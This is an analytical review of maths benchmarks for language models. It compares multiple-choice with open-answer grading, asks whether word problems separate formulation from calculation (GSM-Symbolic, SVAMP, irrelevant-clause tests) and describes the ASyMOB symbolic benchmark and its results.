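In every row, the options raised the score by more than blind guessing would. The 76% for MATH is inferred from two other figures. Chandak and colleagues measured how well each way of marking agreed with the true grading of the open answers, using Scott's π, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Multiple choice scored only 0.26. In 85% of the disagreements, the model had picked the right option but failed to produce the answer unaided. Together these figures imply that it chose correctly on about 60% of the problems it had failed, compared with 25% for blind guessing. Some of that is luck, since a model that fails a problem once may solve it on a second attempt.

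The atmospheric science gaps are the largest. Rounding doesn't explain them, because Ran and colleagues accepted any computed answer within 20% of the stored one, but faulty answer keys did inflate them. Of the 67 templates behind the problems, 19 had faulty answers, and removing those raised the scores for computed answers by 6 to 18 points and the scores with options by only 2 to 6. A model that works out the correct value can't match a wrong key in the open format, but it may still pick that key from a list. After correcting for the faulty templates and for guessing, the gap across six models was still 12 to 27 points.

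Having to write a program probably adds only a small burden for these models. On another set of problems, capable models' scores differed by no more than about 3 points between code and prose. The models' responses suggest a different cause. When a model's program gave a badly wrong value, its multiple-choice response often reached the same value and then chose the nearest option. Sometimes the model said that its result wasn't on the list.

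*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) reports the widest comparison, covering 27 models and 15 benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before starting their working. Choosing the nearest option explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them.

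Part of that gap may come from the grading. Raman and colleagues used a program to extract and check the open answers, and it marked answers with an incorrect extra digit as wrong. They kept only questions whose stored answer the program could read, but it may still have failed to read some models' versions of those answers. Their figures also combine maths with common sense and general knowledge questions.

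The gap between multiple-choice and open-answer scores depended on when the models saw the options. If a model did all its working first and then had to choose in a single token, its multiple-choice score was a good proxy for its open-answer score. Most reasoning models can't answer in a single token, so they start working again once they see the options.

### Answering without the question

Sometimes the options alone give away the answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to pick the right option without seeing the question. On held-out questions it scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. MMLU-Pro's makers had GPT-4 Turbo write extra wrong options to bring the total to ten, which lowered the score expected from guessing but added new clues. In one calculation question, the correct answer was a bare 0, while the other nine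 options ended in "J/K", a unit of entropy.

Options that give away the answer are less of a problem in maths than in most subjects. Raman and colleagues found that the benchmarks whose options gave away the most were generally those written as multiple choice from the start, unlike GSM8K and MATH. The multiple-choice versions they used took their wrong options from actual mistakes by 60 models, which makes those options plausible.

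A model that answers correctly without seeing the question has sometimes worked out what the question was. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the options and then read samples of their working. One model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but models often tried to reconstruct the missing question. When they tried this on a school science test, they had guessed the original question in 83% of the cases where their answer was right, compared with 9% where it was wrong. Reconstructing a question takes knowledge of the subject, though not the ability to carry out a calculation.

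### None of the above

*None of the Others* (2025) tests how much models rely on the right answer being among the options. It replaces that answer with "None of the other answers", which then becomes correct. A model that has memorised the original answer can no longer select it.

Maths scores fall comparatively little under this change. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) reports that accuracy dropped by 18% in college mathematics and 20% in high-school mathematics, but by 66% in business ethics. This is probably because a model can calculate the answer to a maths problem and then see that it is missing, whereas an ethics question asks which listed option is best.

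Even so, the drop in maths is hard to interpret. A model may lose points because it had relied on the list, or because it has learned that "none of the above" is rarely right on real exams. Raman and colleagues also found the opposite habit in reasoning models, which chose "none of the above" 56% of the time when shown only the options, although it was correct in a quarter of cases. They apparently treated the question as a trick. When "none of the above" is correct, a model can also earn the point by miscalculating and getting a number that isn't listed.

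### Which models gain most

Answer options can change a ranking if they raise some models' scores more than others. In the atmospheric science test, DeepSeek-V4-flash beat GPT-5.5 by 8 points with options and lost by 7 without them. The 670 problems come from only 67 templates, so the reversal is less certain than the number of problems suggests. Chandak and colleagues also found significant changes in rank when they removed the options from MMLU-Pro and from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

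Guessing should help weak models most, because they have more questions to guess on. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) found that eliminating options also helps weak models most. The study pooled the options from several questions on one passage or topic into a single list and asked the model to match each question to its answer. This should lower the score of a model that was only ruling out implausible options, but not of one that recognises the right answer. On a reading test, the strongest of 11 models lost 3 points and the two weakest lost 24, which widened the gap between the best and worst scores from 25 points to 46. *From Small to Large* (2026) likewise concludes that, in medicine, options make small models look closer to large ones.

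Raman and colleagues, however, found that large models gained most in raw points. The two results may be compatible, because Eltahir and colleagues had their models answer directly, while Raman and colleagues let theirs work through the options at length. Either way, subtracting a fixed amount from every score cannot correct a multiple-choice ranking.

Pooling the options from five four-option questions into one list of 20 might suit a narrow benchmark well. It lowers the chance of guessing each answer at random from 25% to 5%, and answers to five integrals look much more alike than answers on five different topics. A model could still differentiate all 20 options, though that would take more work.

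### What the format does well

A program can grade multiple-choice answers exactly, without having to decide whether two expressions are equal. Multiple-choice tests can also be very fast to run. *EQUATOR* (2025) cites a test in which Qwen1.5-32B took 7 hours to answer GSM8K in the usual way and 13 minutes to answer a version with four options per question. That is 32 times faster, which easily makes up for the extra questions needed to offset guessing.

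Multiple-choice testing is fast because the model skips the working. The tester asks for a letter and reads off the probability that the model gives to each one. If the model gives the right letter a probability of 0.7, it scores 0.7 on that question, so the score doesn't depend on which answer it happens to sample. In Miller's example of evenly spread success rates, this cuts the variance of the score by two thirds, as much as unlimited repeats would, while asking each question only once.

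*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of advanced maths questions with three options each, scores open-weight models by the probability they assign to the text of each option. This only works if the tester can see those probabilities. Closed models don't expose them, so they have to write out an answer instead, and the two groups effectively take different tests.

The bigger drawback is that a single token leaves no room for working. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested models on 339 problems from South Korea's college entrance exam, rewritten as short-answer questions to remove guessing. GPT-5.1 scored 8.8% when it answered straight away and 93.2% with its reasoning set to high, so you could measure the first ability precisely and still know almost nothing about the second. Chandak and colleagues tried a related method on MATH, scoring each option by its probability given only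 the question. The results agreed with the true grading at close to chance level (Scott's π = 0.07).

Developers can still use quick multiple-choice tests to check whether a model is improving during training. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) found that scores on a multiple-choice version of GSM8K tracked scores on the open-ended version, but rose quickly at first and then slowed, as if the test were too easy.

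Multiple choice is no longer cheaper once models write out their working. Chandak and colleagues tested 17 models on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro and found that they wrote longer responses when given options. Typically a model solved the question first, and if its answer wasn't in the list, it tried again or went through the options one at a time. Open answers cost about the same or less in total, even with a second model grading them.

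### What open answers cost instead

Equivalent forms are a bigger problem for integrals than for most answers. The integral of sin x·cos x is sin²x/2, but −cos²x/2 and −cos 2x/4 are also correct, because they differ from it only by constants. A program that tests whether the model's expression equals the stored one will mark two of these three wrong, so an integration benchmark needs a checker that allows for the constant. (ASyMOB has an answer checker of its own.)

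The grader also has to find the answer in the model's response. Raman and colleagues asked models to put it inside a box command and used a second search pattern when that failed. If one model often omits the box, it loses points for formatting, and adding questions doesn't remove the bias.

Language models now do most of this checking. Chandak and colleagues gave a grading model the question, the stored answer and the response, and asked whether the two answers matched. On MATH, a grader with 1.7 billion parameters reached a Scott's π of 0.97. DeepSeek-V3, which is hundreds of times larger, reached 0.98 with the stored answer but only 0.72 without it. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the grader, for instance by giving several answers.

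Occasional grading errors do much less damage than guessing. A grader that misjudges a fraction e of answers at random multiplies the gap between two models by 1 − 2e. It would have to misjudge one answer in eight to shrink the gap as much as guessing among four options does, and MathArena's grader makes errors far less often than that. Grading is much less reliable when the answer is a passage of prose. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) found that changing the judge moved scores on questions about videos by up to 14.7 points.

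Open-answer questions also have to make sense without the list of options. Chandak and colleagues kept only the questions in MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond that were specific enough and had a single answer, which removed more than half of them. Most calculations meet these criteria, but a question such as "Which of the following series converges?" doesn't.

### Reading a multiple-choice maths score

The correction for guessing gives a rough upper limit on what a model can do without answer options. A score of 80% with four options corresponds to 73%. The true figure is probably well below that, since GPT-5.5 scored 80% with options in the atmospheric science test but computed only 53% of the answers. A low score is more informative. A model that gets 30% with four options can probably solve no more than about 7% of the questions, even with the answers in front of it.

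A small lead on a multiple-choice test doesn't show which model would do better without options. A high score also doesn't show that a model can do the calculation, particularly when checking an answer is easier than finding it, as with integrals and equations. So Shalyt and colleagues are right that the format lowers the difficulty. That is a reason to ask for open answers in both broad and narrow tests, but open answers alone won't prevent saturation, since Akhtar and colleagues found that format didn't predict it.

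## What does a word problem measure?

Switching to open answers doesn't settle the complaint by Shalyt and colleagues that word problems mix building a mathematical expression with solving it.

### Two steps and one score

One GSM8K question describes a boy who has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys, and the question asks how many balls were in the tube. The first step, formulation, gives 62 − (31 + 8 + 9). The second, calculation, gives 62 − 48 = 14.

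A model that overlooks the rings writes 62 − (31 + 8) and answers 23, which is a formulation error. A model that writes the right expression but adds the three numbers to 47 answers 15, which is a calculation error. *MathDebugger* (2025), a benchmark for diagnosing errors in maths data, uses the same rule, under which a wrong initial expression is a logic error and a mistake in evaluating a correct one is a computing error. If a solution contains both, only the earlier one counts. Someone has to read the working to apply this rule. A benchmark that checks only final answers scores both 23 and 15 as zero.

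Suppose a model finds the right expression with probability f and calculates correctly with probability c. If the two kinds of error are independent, its score is f × c. A model at 95% on formulation and 90% on calculation scores 85.5%, and so does a model with those figures reversed. A score of 85.5% could come from any formulation rate between 85.5% and 100%. If the errors aren't independent, the same two models could score anywhere from 85%, when the errors never fall on the same question, to 90%, when they overlap as much as possible.

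Both models score 85.5%, so adding questions narrows the margin of error but never separates them. With a reliable calculator, though, the first would score 95% and the second 90%. By Wang's rule for paired comparisons, a test that required only the expression would need about 220 questions to detect that 5-point gap.

### Testing each step alone

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on GSM8K in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* ("CoT" is chain of thought, the written working.) They gave four versions of each question to models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In their example, Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes.

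| The model sees | It must produce | Step tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The story | 10 | Both |
| 12 × (50/60) | 10 | Calculation |
| The story | 12 × (50/60) | Formulation |
| The story with $x an hour and y minutes | x × (y/60) | Formulation |

When the models had to answer without any working, they were worse at calculating than at setting up the problem. Llama 3 8B wrote the correct algebraic expression for 45.7% of the questions, and Qwen2.5 32B did so for 76.8%. On arithmetic that was already set up for them, they can have scored at most 35.2% and 41.8%, because writing out their working raised those scores by 64.8 and 58.2 points, and a score can't exceed 100%.

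Showing working helped models mainly with the calculation. Averaged over four models, it added 62.8 points on the whole problem and 58.7 on calculating a given expression, but only 17.6 on writing the expression with numbers and 6.7 on writing it with letters. A low GSM8K score without working is therefore poor evidence that a model misunderstood the stories.

The result depends on the problems used. Cheng and colleagues also tested models on SVAMP, a set of word problems that each need only one operation. Even the smallest models calculated well on these, often better than they formulated the problems. Formulation also matters more in harder problems. *From Abstract to Contextual* (2026) presented competition problems as scenarios and asked models to recover only the underlying mathematical problem. Qwen3-4B succeeded 84.8% of the time on problems from MATH-500, 64.6% on the 2024 AIME and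 47.1% on the 2025 AIME.

A separately measured formulation score only approximates f in the formula. When it showed its working, Llama 3 8B must have solved at least 64.8% of the whole GSM8K problems, yet it wrote the right expression in letters for only 56.7%. If the letter test measured exactly the first step of a solution, the model couldn't have solved more problems than it formulated. Numbers were probably easier because the model could take the problem one operation at a time, without ever writing the whole formula. Grading also adds some noise. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare the expressions, and it agreed with their judgement on 94% of 120 samples. In one of the disagreements, it accepted 12y as equal to (12/x) × y.

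*From Abstract to Contextual* deals with this by measuring how formulating a problem relates to solving it. Its "formulation sufficiency" is the share of correctly formulated problems that the model solves, and its "formulation necessity" is the share of solved problems that the model formulated correctly. A necessity well below 100% means that a model often solves problems that it fails to formulate correctly when asked.

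Cheng and colleagues also found signs of the two steps inside the models. Llama 3 8B processes text through a stack of layers. On one-operation problems that it answered without writing out steps, the choice of operation appeared around layers 13 and 14, the numbers appeared at layers 15 and 16, and the calculation began at layer 18. The researchers then copied the internal state at the earlier layers from a problem about 5 + 3 into a run on a problem about 11 − 7. This made the answer 18, which is 11 + 7, more probable. The copying transferred the addition but not the numbers, so the two steps are partly separate mechanisms, at least on simple problems.

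### SVAMP and small changes of wording

*Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?* (Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal, 2021), an earlier study of formulation, introduced SVAMP. The models it tested output only an expression, which a program evaluated, so an arithmetic slip could not cause a wrong answer. The best model scored 88.7% on MAWPS and 82.2% on ASDiv-A, two sets of primary-school problems.

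Patel and colleagues then deleted the question at the end of each test problem and left only the story. The best model still got 77.7% and 64.4% right on the two test sets. A model with no access to word order reached 77.9% on MAWPS. It seemed to rely on single words. It correctly multiplied 3 by 8 when John delivered 3 letters at every house and visited 8 houses. It also multiplied when he delivered 3 letters at every house and 24 in all, and the problem was to find the number of houses, so it answered 72 instead of 8.

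SVAMP consists of variations on 100 problems from ASDiv-A. In one of the original problems, Jack has 8 pens, Mary has 5, and Jack gives Mary 3. The question is how many pens Jack has left, which is 8 − 3. If the question asks about Mary instead, the expression becomes 5 + 3. If it asks about Jack but Mary gives him the 3 pens, it becomes 8 + 3. Reordering the sentences of the original problem leaves the expression at 8 − 3. A model that reacts to surface cues will tend to fail at least one of these versions.

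The best model solved 43.8% of SVAMP, about half its score on the problems SVAMP was adapted from. The models tested were small networks trained on a few thousand problems, so the result is weak evidence about current language models. The design is still useful because each variation changes the text slightly and has a known effect on the correct expression.

### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, took a similar approach to large language models. The team, mostly at Apple, turned 100 questions from the GSM8K test set into templates. In the toy question, the names and numbers became variables, with a permitted range for each number and conditions that keep the answer valid. They generated 50 variants from each template, giving 50 sets of 100 questions. They tested 25 models, giving each one eight worked examples and asking it to reason step by step.

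They report that 21 of the 25 models did better on the 100 original questions than on a typical set of variants. The table gives five of these models' scores, in per cent.

| Model | Originals | Variants | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B (instruction-tuned) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
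| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

In GSM-Symbolic, changing only the names made little difference to the average score, while changing the numbers lowered it. This fits poorly with Shalyt and colleagues' description of the benchmark as mainly a test of phrasing, because changing the names affects only the phrasing.

Each extra clause in a word problem adds something to formulate and something to calculate, so a falling score can't show which step became harder. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. Adding another price cut after 25 minutes brings the cost to $24, and adding a 25% discount on bills over $10 brings it to $18.

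The irrelevant-clause test, GSM-NoOp, adds a statement that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. This tests formulation, since the model has to decide which numbers belong in the expression.

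Every model did much worse, and Phi-3-mini lost more than 65 points. Llama 3 8B did no better when shown eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models don't carry out genuine logical reasoning and instead try to replicate reasoning steps from their training data.

### How much of the drop was real

In the ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov soon re-analysed the published scores and raised a statistical objection to the conclusion about reasoning.

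They began with the spread between sets of variants, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated as a sign of fragile reasoning. Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst sets were about 15 points apart. But if a model gets 82% of questions right, its best and worst scores on 50 independent sets of 100 questions would differ by about 17 points by chance alone. The actual spread was probably smaller because every set used the same 100 templates, which kept the mix of easy and hard questions fixed.

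They then compared each model's score on the originals with its score on the variants. For 21 of the 25 models, the difference was not statistically significant. Three did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better. Two of those four results look like copying errors in the original table. It lists the same variant score, 25.6%, for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. It also lists the same variant score, 74.6%, for both versions of Llama 3 8B.

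This re-analysis doesn't rule out real drops. With only 100 original questions and scores near 85%, the test could reliably detect only drops of about 10 points or more, and most of the reported drops were smaller. Ivanova and colleagues tested the largest model from each of seven families together and found weak evidence of a real decline (p = 0.047). The evidence was weaker for the smallest models (p = 0.078).

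One possible cause of the decline is that the new numbers are larger. In the toy template, the total ranges from 100 to 500, compared with 62 in the original question, and the number of bouncy balls ranges from 85 to 200, compared with 14. Ivanova and colleagues measured how accurately Phi-3.5-mini adds numbers of different lengths. From this they estimated that it would get all three operations in the toy question right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges, and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference would account for most of the model's 5.9-point drop, though it comes from one template. For Llama 3 8B, the same calculation gave a difference of less than one point.

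Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this explanation and thought it unlikely. They extracted the equations from Gemma 2 9B's solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If a solution contains four equations and one error makes the answer wrong, that difference would lower the score by about 2 points, but Gemma's score fell by 8.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models. Because they had the answers to every question, they could use a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty. Eight models showed a significant change between originals and variants. The variants contained larger numbers overall, and after adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight.

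They also asked the eight models to write a short Python program for each problem and had a computer run it, so the models didn't have to do the calculation. With code, larger numbers no longer predicted errors. Phi-2's drop persisted in two prose formats and disappeared with code, so it was probably struggling with arithmetic. Gemma 2B's drop disappeared when the prompt made it list the given quantities and the goal first, which suggests that it had been losing track of what each number referred to. These diagnoses are tentative because they rest on some results crossing the 5% threshold and others not, and one crossed it at p = 0.0495.

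Large numbers may still make word problems harder for a model that has a calculator. In *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Shrestha, Kim and Ross varied the size of the numbers in GSM8K questions and graded logical errors separately from arithmetic ones. Długosz and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that larger numbers often disrupt a model's reasoning as well as its arithmetic.

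Gemma 2 9B is the best remaining case for the original claim. Its drop appeared only with the standard GSM8K prompt, and larger numbers don't seem to explain it. The only explanation Długosz and colleagues could offer was that the model was repeating patterns from its training data. That fits the evidence from GSM1k that several families of small models had partly memorised GSM8K. But memorising some questions is a much smaller failing than being unable to reason.

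In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a model that solved a question by truly understanding it would also solve every version with different names, and Gemma 2 9B doesn't. This is a fair point about reliability, but a model that solves most versions may be either reasoning imperfectly or matching patterns, and the test can't show which.

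### The irrelevant clause, again

Ivanova and colleagues found that the drop on the irrelevant-clause test was statistically significant for all 25 models. The dispute is over whether the added clauses were really irrelevant.

Apple did not release the GSM-NoOp questions, so the LessWrong post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports results on a reconstructed set. Claude Opus 4.6 added a distracting clause to each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, and 945 of the modified questions were usable. GPT-4o, Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered them, and their scores fell almost as much as in the original paper. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the added clauses to be truly irrelevant. On the questions with those clauses, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically significant.

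The test used the version of GPT-4o that was current when the original paper came out. That model had lost about 32 points in the paper, but the loss disappeared in the test. Because the model was the same, the change must come from the choice of clauses, not from progress in AI.

A typical rejected clause says that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which might well lead a careful reader to change the total. A clause that was kept mentions a 15% discount on orders of 50 or more, in a question about a smaller order.

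The filter may have been too strict, though. It also removed a clause about last month's sale price, which a careful reader would ignore when asked about the current price. The original paper shows o1-preview making this kind of mistake. A question about the current cost of some school supplies mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year, and the model took 10% off, answering $261.90 instead of $291. If the audit discarded questions like that one as ambiguous, it also discarded some real failures.

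Opus 4.6 also audited the clauses and kept 36% of them, three times as many as GPT-5.5. The two models agreed only modestly on which clauses to keep, but the drops in score were statistically indistinguishable from zero with either selection. With 117 questions and scores near 95%, a paired comparison can reliably detect only drops of at least 5 or 6 points. It would have detected a general inability to ignore irrelevant facts, but these models may still have a small weakness. For the small models of 2024, nobody can tell how much of the loss came from ambiguous clauses until Apple releases the questions or someone tests those models on audited questions.

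### The case for keeping the steps together

Shalyt and colleagues treat the mixture of text and calculation as a flaw, but people who use a model for practical work usually need both. A clerk who asks a model to check an invoice wants the right total, and it makes little difference to the clerk whether a wrong total came from misreading a line or adding badly. A mixed task directly measures whether the model gets the total right.

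In the survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) notes that one wrong intermediate number ruins a sound chain of reasoning, and mentions financial summaries that miscopied figures from earnings reports and clinical systems that failed to compare doses. A test that only checks whether a model sets up a problem correctly would miss many such failures. Ni also compares Number Cookbook, which has 17 elementary tasks on bare numbers, with NumericBench, which places numbers in passages of text. Scores on the first don't reliably predict scores on the second.

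Multiplying two separate scores is therefore a poor substitute for testing the whole task. Llama 3 8B solved more problems than it seemed able to formulate on the letter test. A model may also reject an answer that makes no sense in the story, such as a negative number of kiwis, and try again, which it can't do with a bare expression.

But a mixed task is a good guide to practical use only if it resembles that use. GSM8K's stories usually contain the numbers needed for the answer and little else. Invoices also contain dates, reference numbers and last month's prices, so a question with an irrelevant clause is in some ways more realistic than an ordinary one. Real requests can also be ambiguous, and the best response may be to ask what the person meant or to state an assumption. A grader that compares one number with the stored answer gives no credit for either.

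### What each kind of question can show

The right design depends on the claim that a tester wants to make.

| Design | What a good or bad score supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary word problem | How often the model gets from such a text to the right answer | Which step failed |
| Ready-made expression | How reliably it calculates | Whether it would find the expression |
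| Expression only | How often it chooses the right numbers and operations | Whether it would finish the problem |
| Same story, new numbers | Whether success depends on the particular numbers | Whether memory or arithmetic is to blame |
| Same story, altered question | Whether it responds to what the question asks | How it copes with longer problems |
| Irrelevant clause, checked for ambiguity | Whether it can ignore facts that don't matter | What it does when relevance is unclear |

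The best way to locate a weakness is to give the same models the same problems in several of these forms, as Cheng and colleagues did. A drop on a single form could have many causes, so it can't show that a model doesn't reason. For example, a model that formulates every problem perfectly but sometimes miscalculates would also do worse with larger numbers.

Shalyt and colleagues want to measure how well models manipulate symbols. For that purpose a story only adds a source of error, so purely symbolic questions are the right choice. A high score on such questions would still not show that a model can find the right integral in an engineer's description of a problem.

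## What has a narrow benchmark found that a broad one missed?

Shalyt and colleagues built ASyMOB to test symbolic skill without word problems. A program generates variants of its 100 seed questions, bringing the total to 35,368. The seeds are 30 integrals, 23 differential equations, 22 series, 15 limits and 10 questions on hypergeometric functions, a family of functions defined by power series. Shalyt and colleagues took 55 of the seeds from existing university-level benchmarks and olympiads and wrote the other 45 to fill gaps. ASyMOB is narrow in the looser sense, since it covers a few related skills rather than just one.

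### One limit and its variants

One seed asks for the limit, as x approaches 0, of

(2·tan(x/2) / x)^(3/x²)

When x is small, 2·tan(x/2)/x is about 1 + x²/12. Raising that to the power 3/x² gives e^(1/4) in the limit.

Shalyt and colleagues first add letters to the question by hand. Here A multiplies the whole expression, B multiplies each x, and C multiplies the exponent. The answer becomes A·e^(C/4). B disappears because the substitution t = Bx restores the original limit. A program then removes letters or replaces them with numbers or complicated expressions that equal 1.

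| Type of change | Example for this seed | Answer | Variants of this seed | Total in ASyMOB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (the seed) | As above | e^(1/4) | 1 | 100 |
| Symbolic | A, B and C added, or only some of them | A·e^(C/4) | 7 | 1,348 |
| Numeric, every letter | 17, 91 and 57 for A, B and C | 17·e^(57/4) | 11 | 1,100 |
| Numeric, one letter | 838310 for C, A and B removed | e^(838310/4) | 30 | 3,490 |
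| Numeric, repeated draws | Random two- and three-digit numbers, 50 draws each | Depends on the draw | 100 | 10,000 |
| Equivalence, one letter | sin²(−Fx) + cos²(Fx) for C, A and B removed | e^(1/4) | 30 | 3,490 |
| Equivalence, every letter | A different expression equal to 1 for each letter | e^(1/4) | 120 | 15,840 |

The equivalence changes use five kinds of identity, each in an easy and a hard version. One of the hard ones is sinh(log(Ax + √(A²x² + 1))) / (Ax). This logarithm is the inverse sinh of Ax, so the numerator is Ax and the fraction is 1.

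The changes are meant to preserve the method of solution. For example, the integral of x²eˣ can become the integral of x²e^(Fx), because integration by parts still works. It can't become the integral of x^(2B)·eˣ, because the answer would then require the gamma function, which the original problem doesn't involve.

Equivalence variants make up 55% of ASyMOB and purely symbolic variants 4%, so the overall score mostly measures performance on long expressions. Seeds also count unequally, because a seed with two added letters produces 195 questions and one with five produces 483. The seven seeds with five added letters are easier than average, with a success rate of 86.6% on the original questions, compared with about 74% for all 100 seeds.

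### Checking the answers

The prompt includes an instruction to end with "The final answer is:" and a single expression in LaTeX, a typesetting language. A program finds the expression and converts it to SymPy. When the conversion fails, as it did about 9% of the time, Gemini 2.0 Flash translates the expression instead. Gemini receives only the final expression and does not judge whether the answer is right.

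The program then compares the expression with the stored answer in two ways. It subtracts one from the other and uses SymPy to try to simplify the difference to zero. It also substitutes random values for the letters five times and checks that the two expressions agree to within 0.002%. An answer that passes either test counts as correct. For an indefinite integral, the two expressions may differ by a constant, so all three forms of the integral of sin x·cos x would count as correct.

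Shalyt and colleagues left out the responses that they couldn't convert or test. Conversion worked for 96.1% of responses and testing for 97.6% of the converted expressions, so they excluded about 6% in total. They note that a failed conversion usually means a broken or irrelevant answer. If every excluded response was wrong, a reported score of 78% should be about 73%. A model that writes more unreadable answers than other models could therefore gain a few points, which is enough to matter in a close comparison.

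Generating questions with a program avoids new slips in individual questions, but an error in a seed question or its symbolic version would spread to hundreds of variants. Shalyt and colleagues therefore checked the seed questions with algebra software. While collecting them, they found an integral in an older benchmark where an answer containing x⁸/7 instead of x⁸/8 had received full marks.

### Three models with the same total

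ASyMOB tested 13 models, five of them both with and without code, for 18 set-ups in total. Average success fell from 74.6% on the seed questions to 46.8% on the full set. The table gives scores without code, in per cent.

| Model | Seeds | Symbolic | Numeric | Equivalence | Repeated draws | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 75.9 | 72.6 | 84.7 | 69.5 | 78.5 |
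| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 78.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 | 75.2 | 78.3 |
| o4-mini | 95 | 71.8 | 78.1 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87 | 69.7 | 64.1 | 53.4 | 51.2 | 54.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 38.7 | 58.8 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 79 | 65.6 | 59.8 | 39.8 | 50.1 | 46.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78 | 64.2 | 59.5 | 39.2 | 48.2 | 45.4 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 34.5 | 32.3 | 9.3 | 21.6 | 16.8 |

The top three models are within half a point of each other overall, but Gemini 2.5 Flash leads on equivalence changes, DeepSeek-R1 on symbolic changes and o4-mini on numerical changes. If the four kinds of variant counted equally, DeepSeek-R1 would be first with 77.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash third with 75.7%. The overall ranking of a narrow benchmark depends on its mix of questions, as a broad one's does.

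It is less clear how reliable these profiles are. DeepSeek-R1's 7-point lead over o4-mini on symbolic changes is about four standard errors if the 1,348 questions are independent, but about one if only the 100 seeds are independent.

The larger differences between models are reliable, and the seeds alone would not have shown some of them. With code, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 91 of the 100 seeds and o4-mini solved 92, but on the full set they scored 58.1% and 76.1%. Repeated draws also measure how much a model's results vary when only the numbers change, which a benchmark with one version of each question can't do. On seeds that a model usually solved, its results varied about as much as if it had failed on one set of numbers in eight.

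A broad test would have shown much of this too. Shalyt and colleagues report a general correlation between scores on ASyMOB and on competition benchmarks such as the 2025 AIME. Their clearest exception is DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write formal proofs that a computer can check. It solved 88.9% of the proof benchmark MiniF2F and beat Gemini 2.5 on another, PutnamBench. On ASyMOB it was behind DeepSeek-R1 in every category and less than a point ahead of DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from. At least for this model, skill at formal proofs doesn't carry over to calculating integrals and limits. The proof benchmarks didn't show this because they set a different kind of task, not because they covered too many topics.

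Splitting the scores by topic shows where models still had room to improve. The average score was highest on limits, at 59.5%, and lowest on integrals, at 42.6%. The top three models scored 92% to 94% on limits, which is close to saturation, but 70% to 72% on integrals.

*IntegralBench* (2025) is narrower still and contains only definite integrals taken from academic sources. Qwen3-235B, the best of nine models, got 50.2% of the numerical answers and 56.2% of the symbolic ones right. QwQ, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, beat larger models including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7. The best models solve about half the set, which by the information formula makes it about as well matched to them as possible.

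These results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published ASyMOB scores for 2026 models. Models that have since saturated FrontierMath would probably saturate much of ASyMOB too.

### What code added

When GPT-4o could run code, its score rose from 40% to 76% on the seeds and from 16.8% to 35.3% on the full set. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained about 3 points overall. The other three models with a code option did worse when they used it. GPT-4.1 lost 2.7 points, o4-mini lost 2, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 9, mostly on equivalence changes. Shalyt and colleagues describe the strongest models as no longer benefiting from code, which understates Gemini 2.5 Flash's loss.

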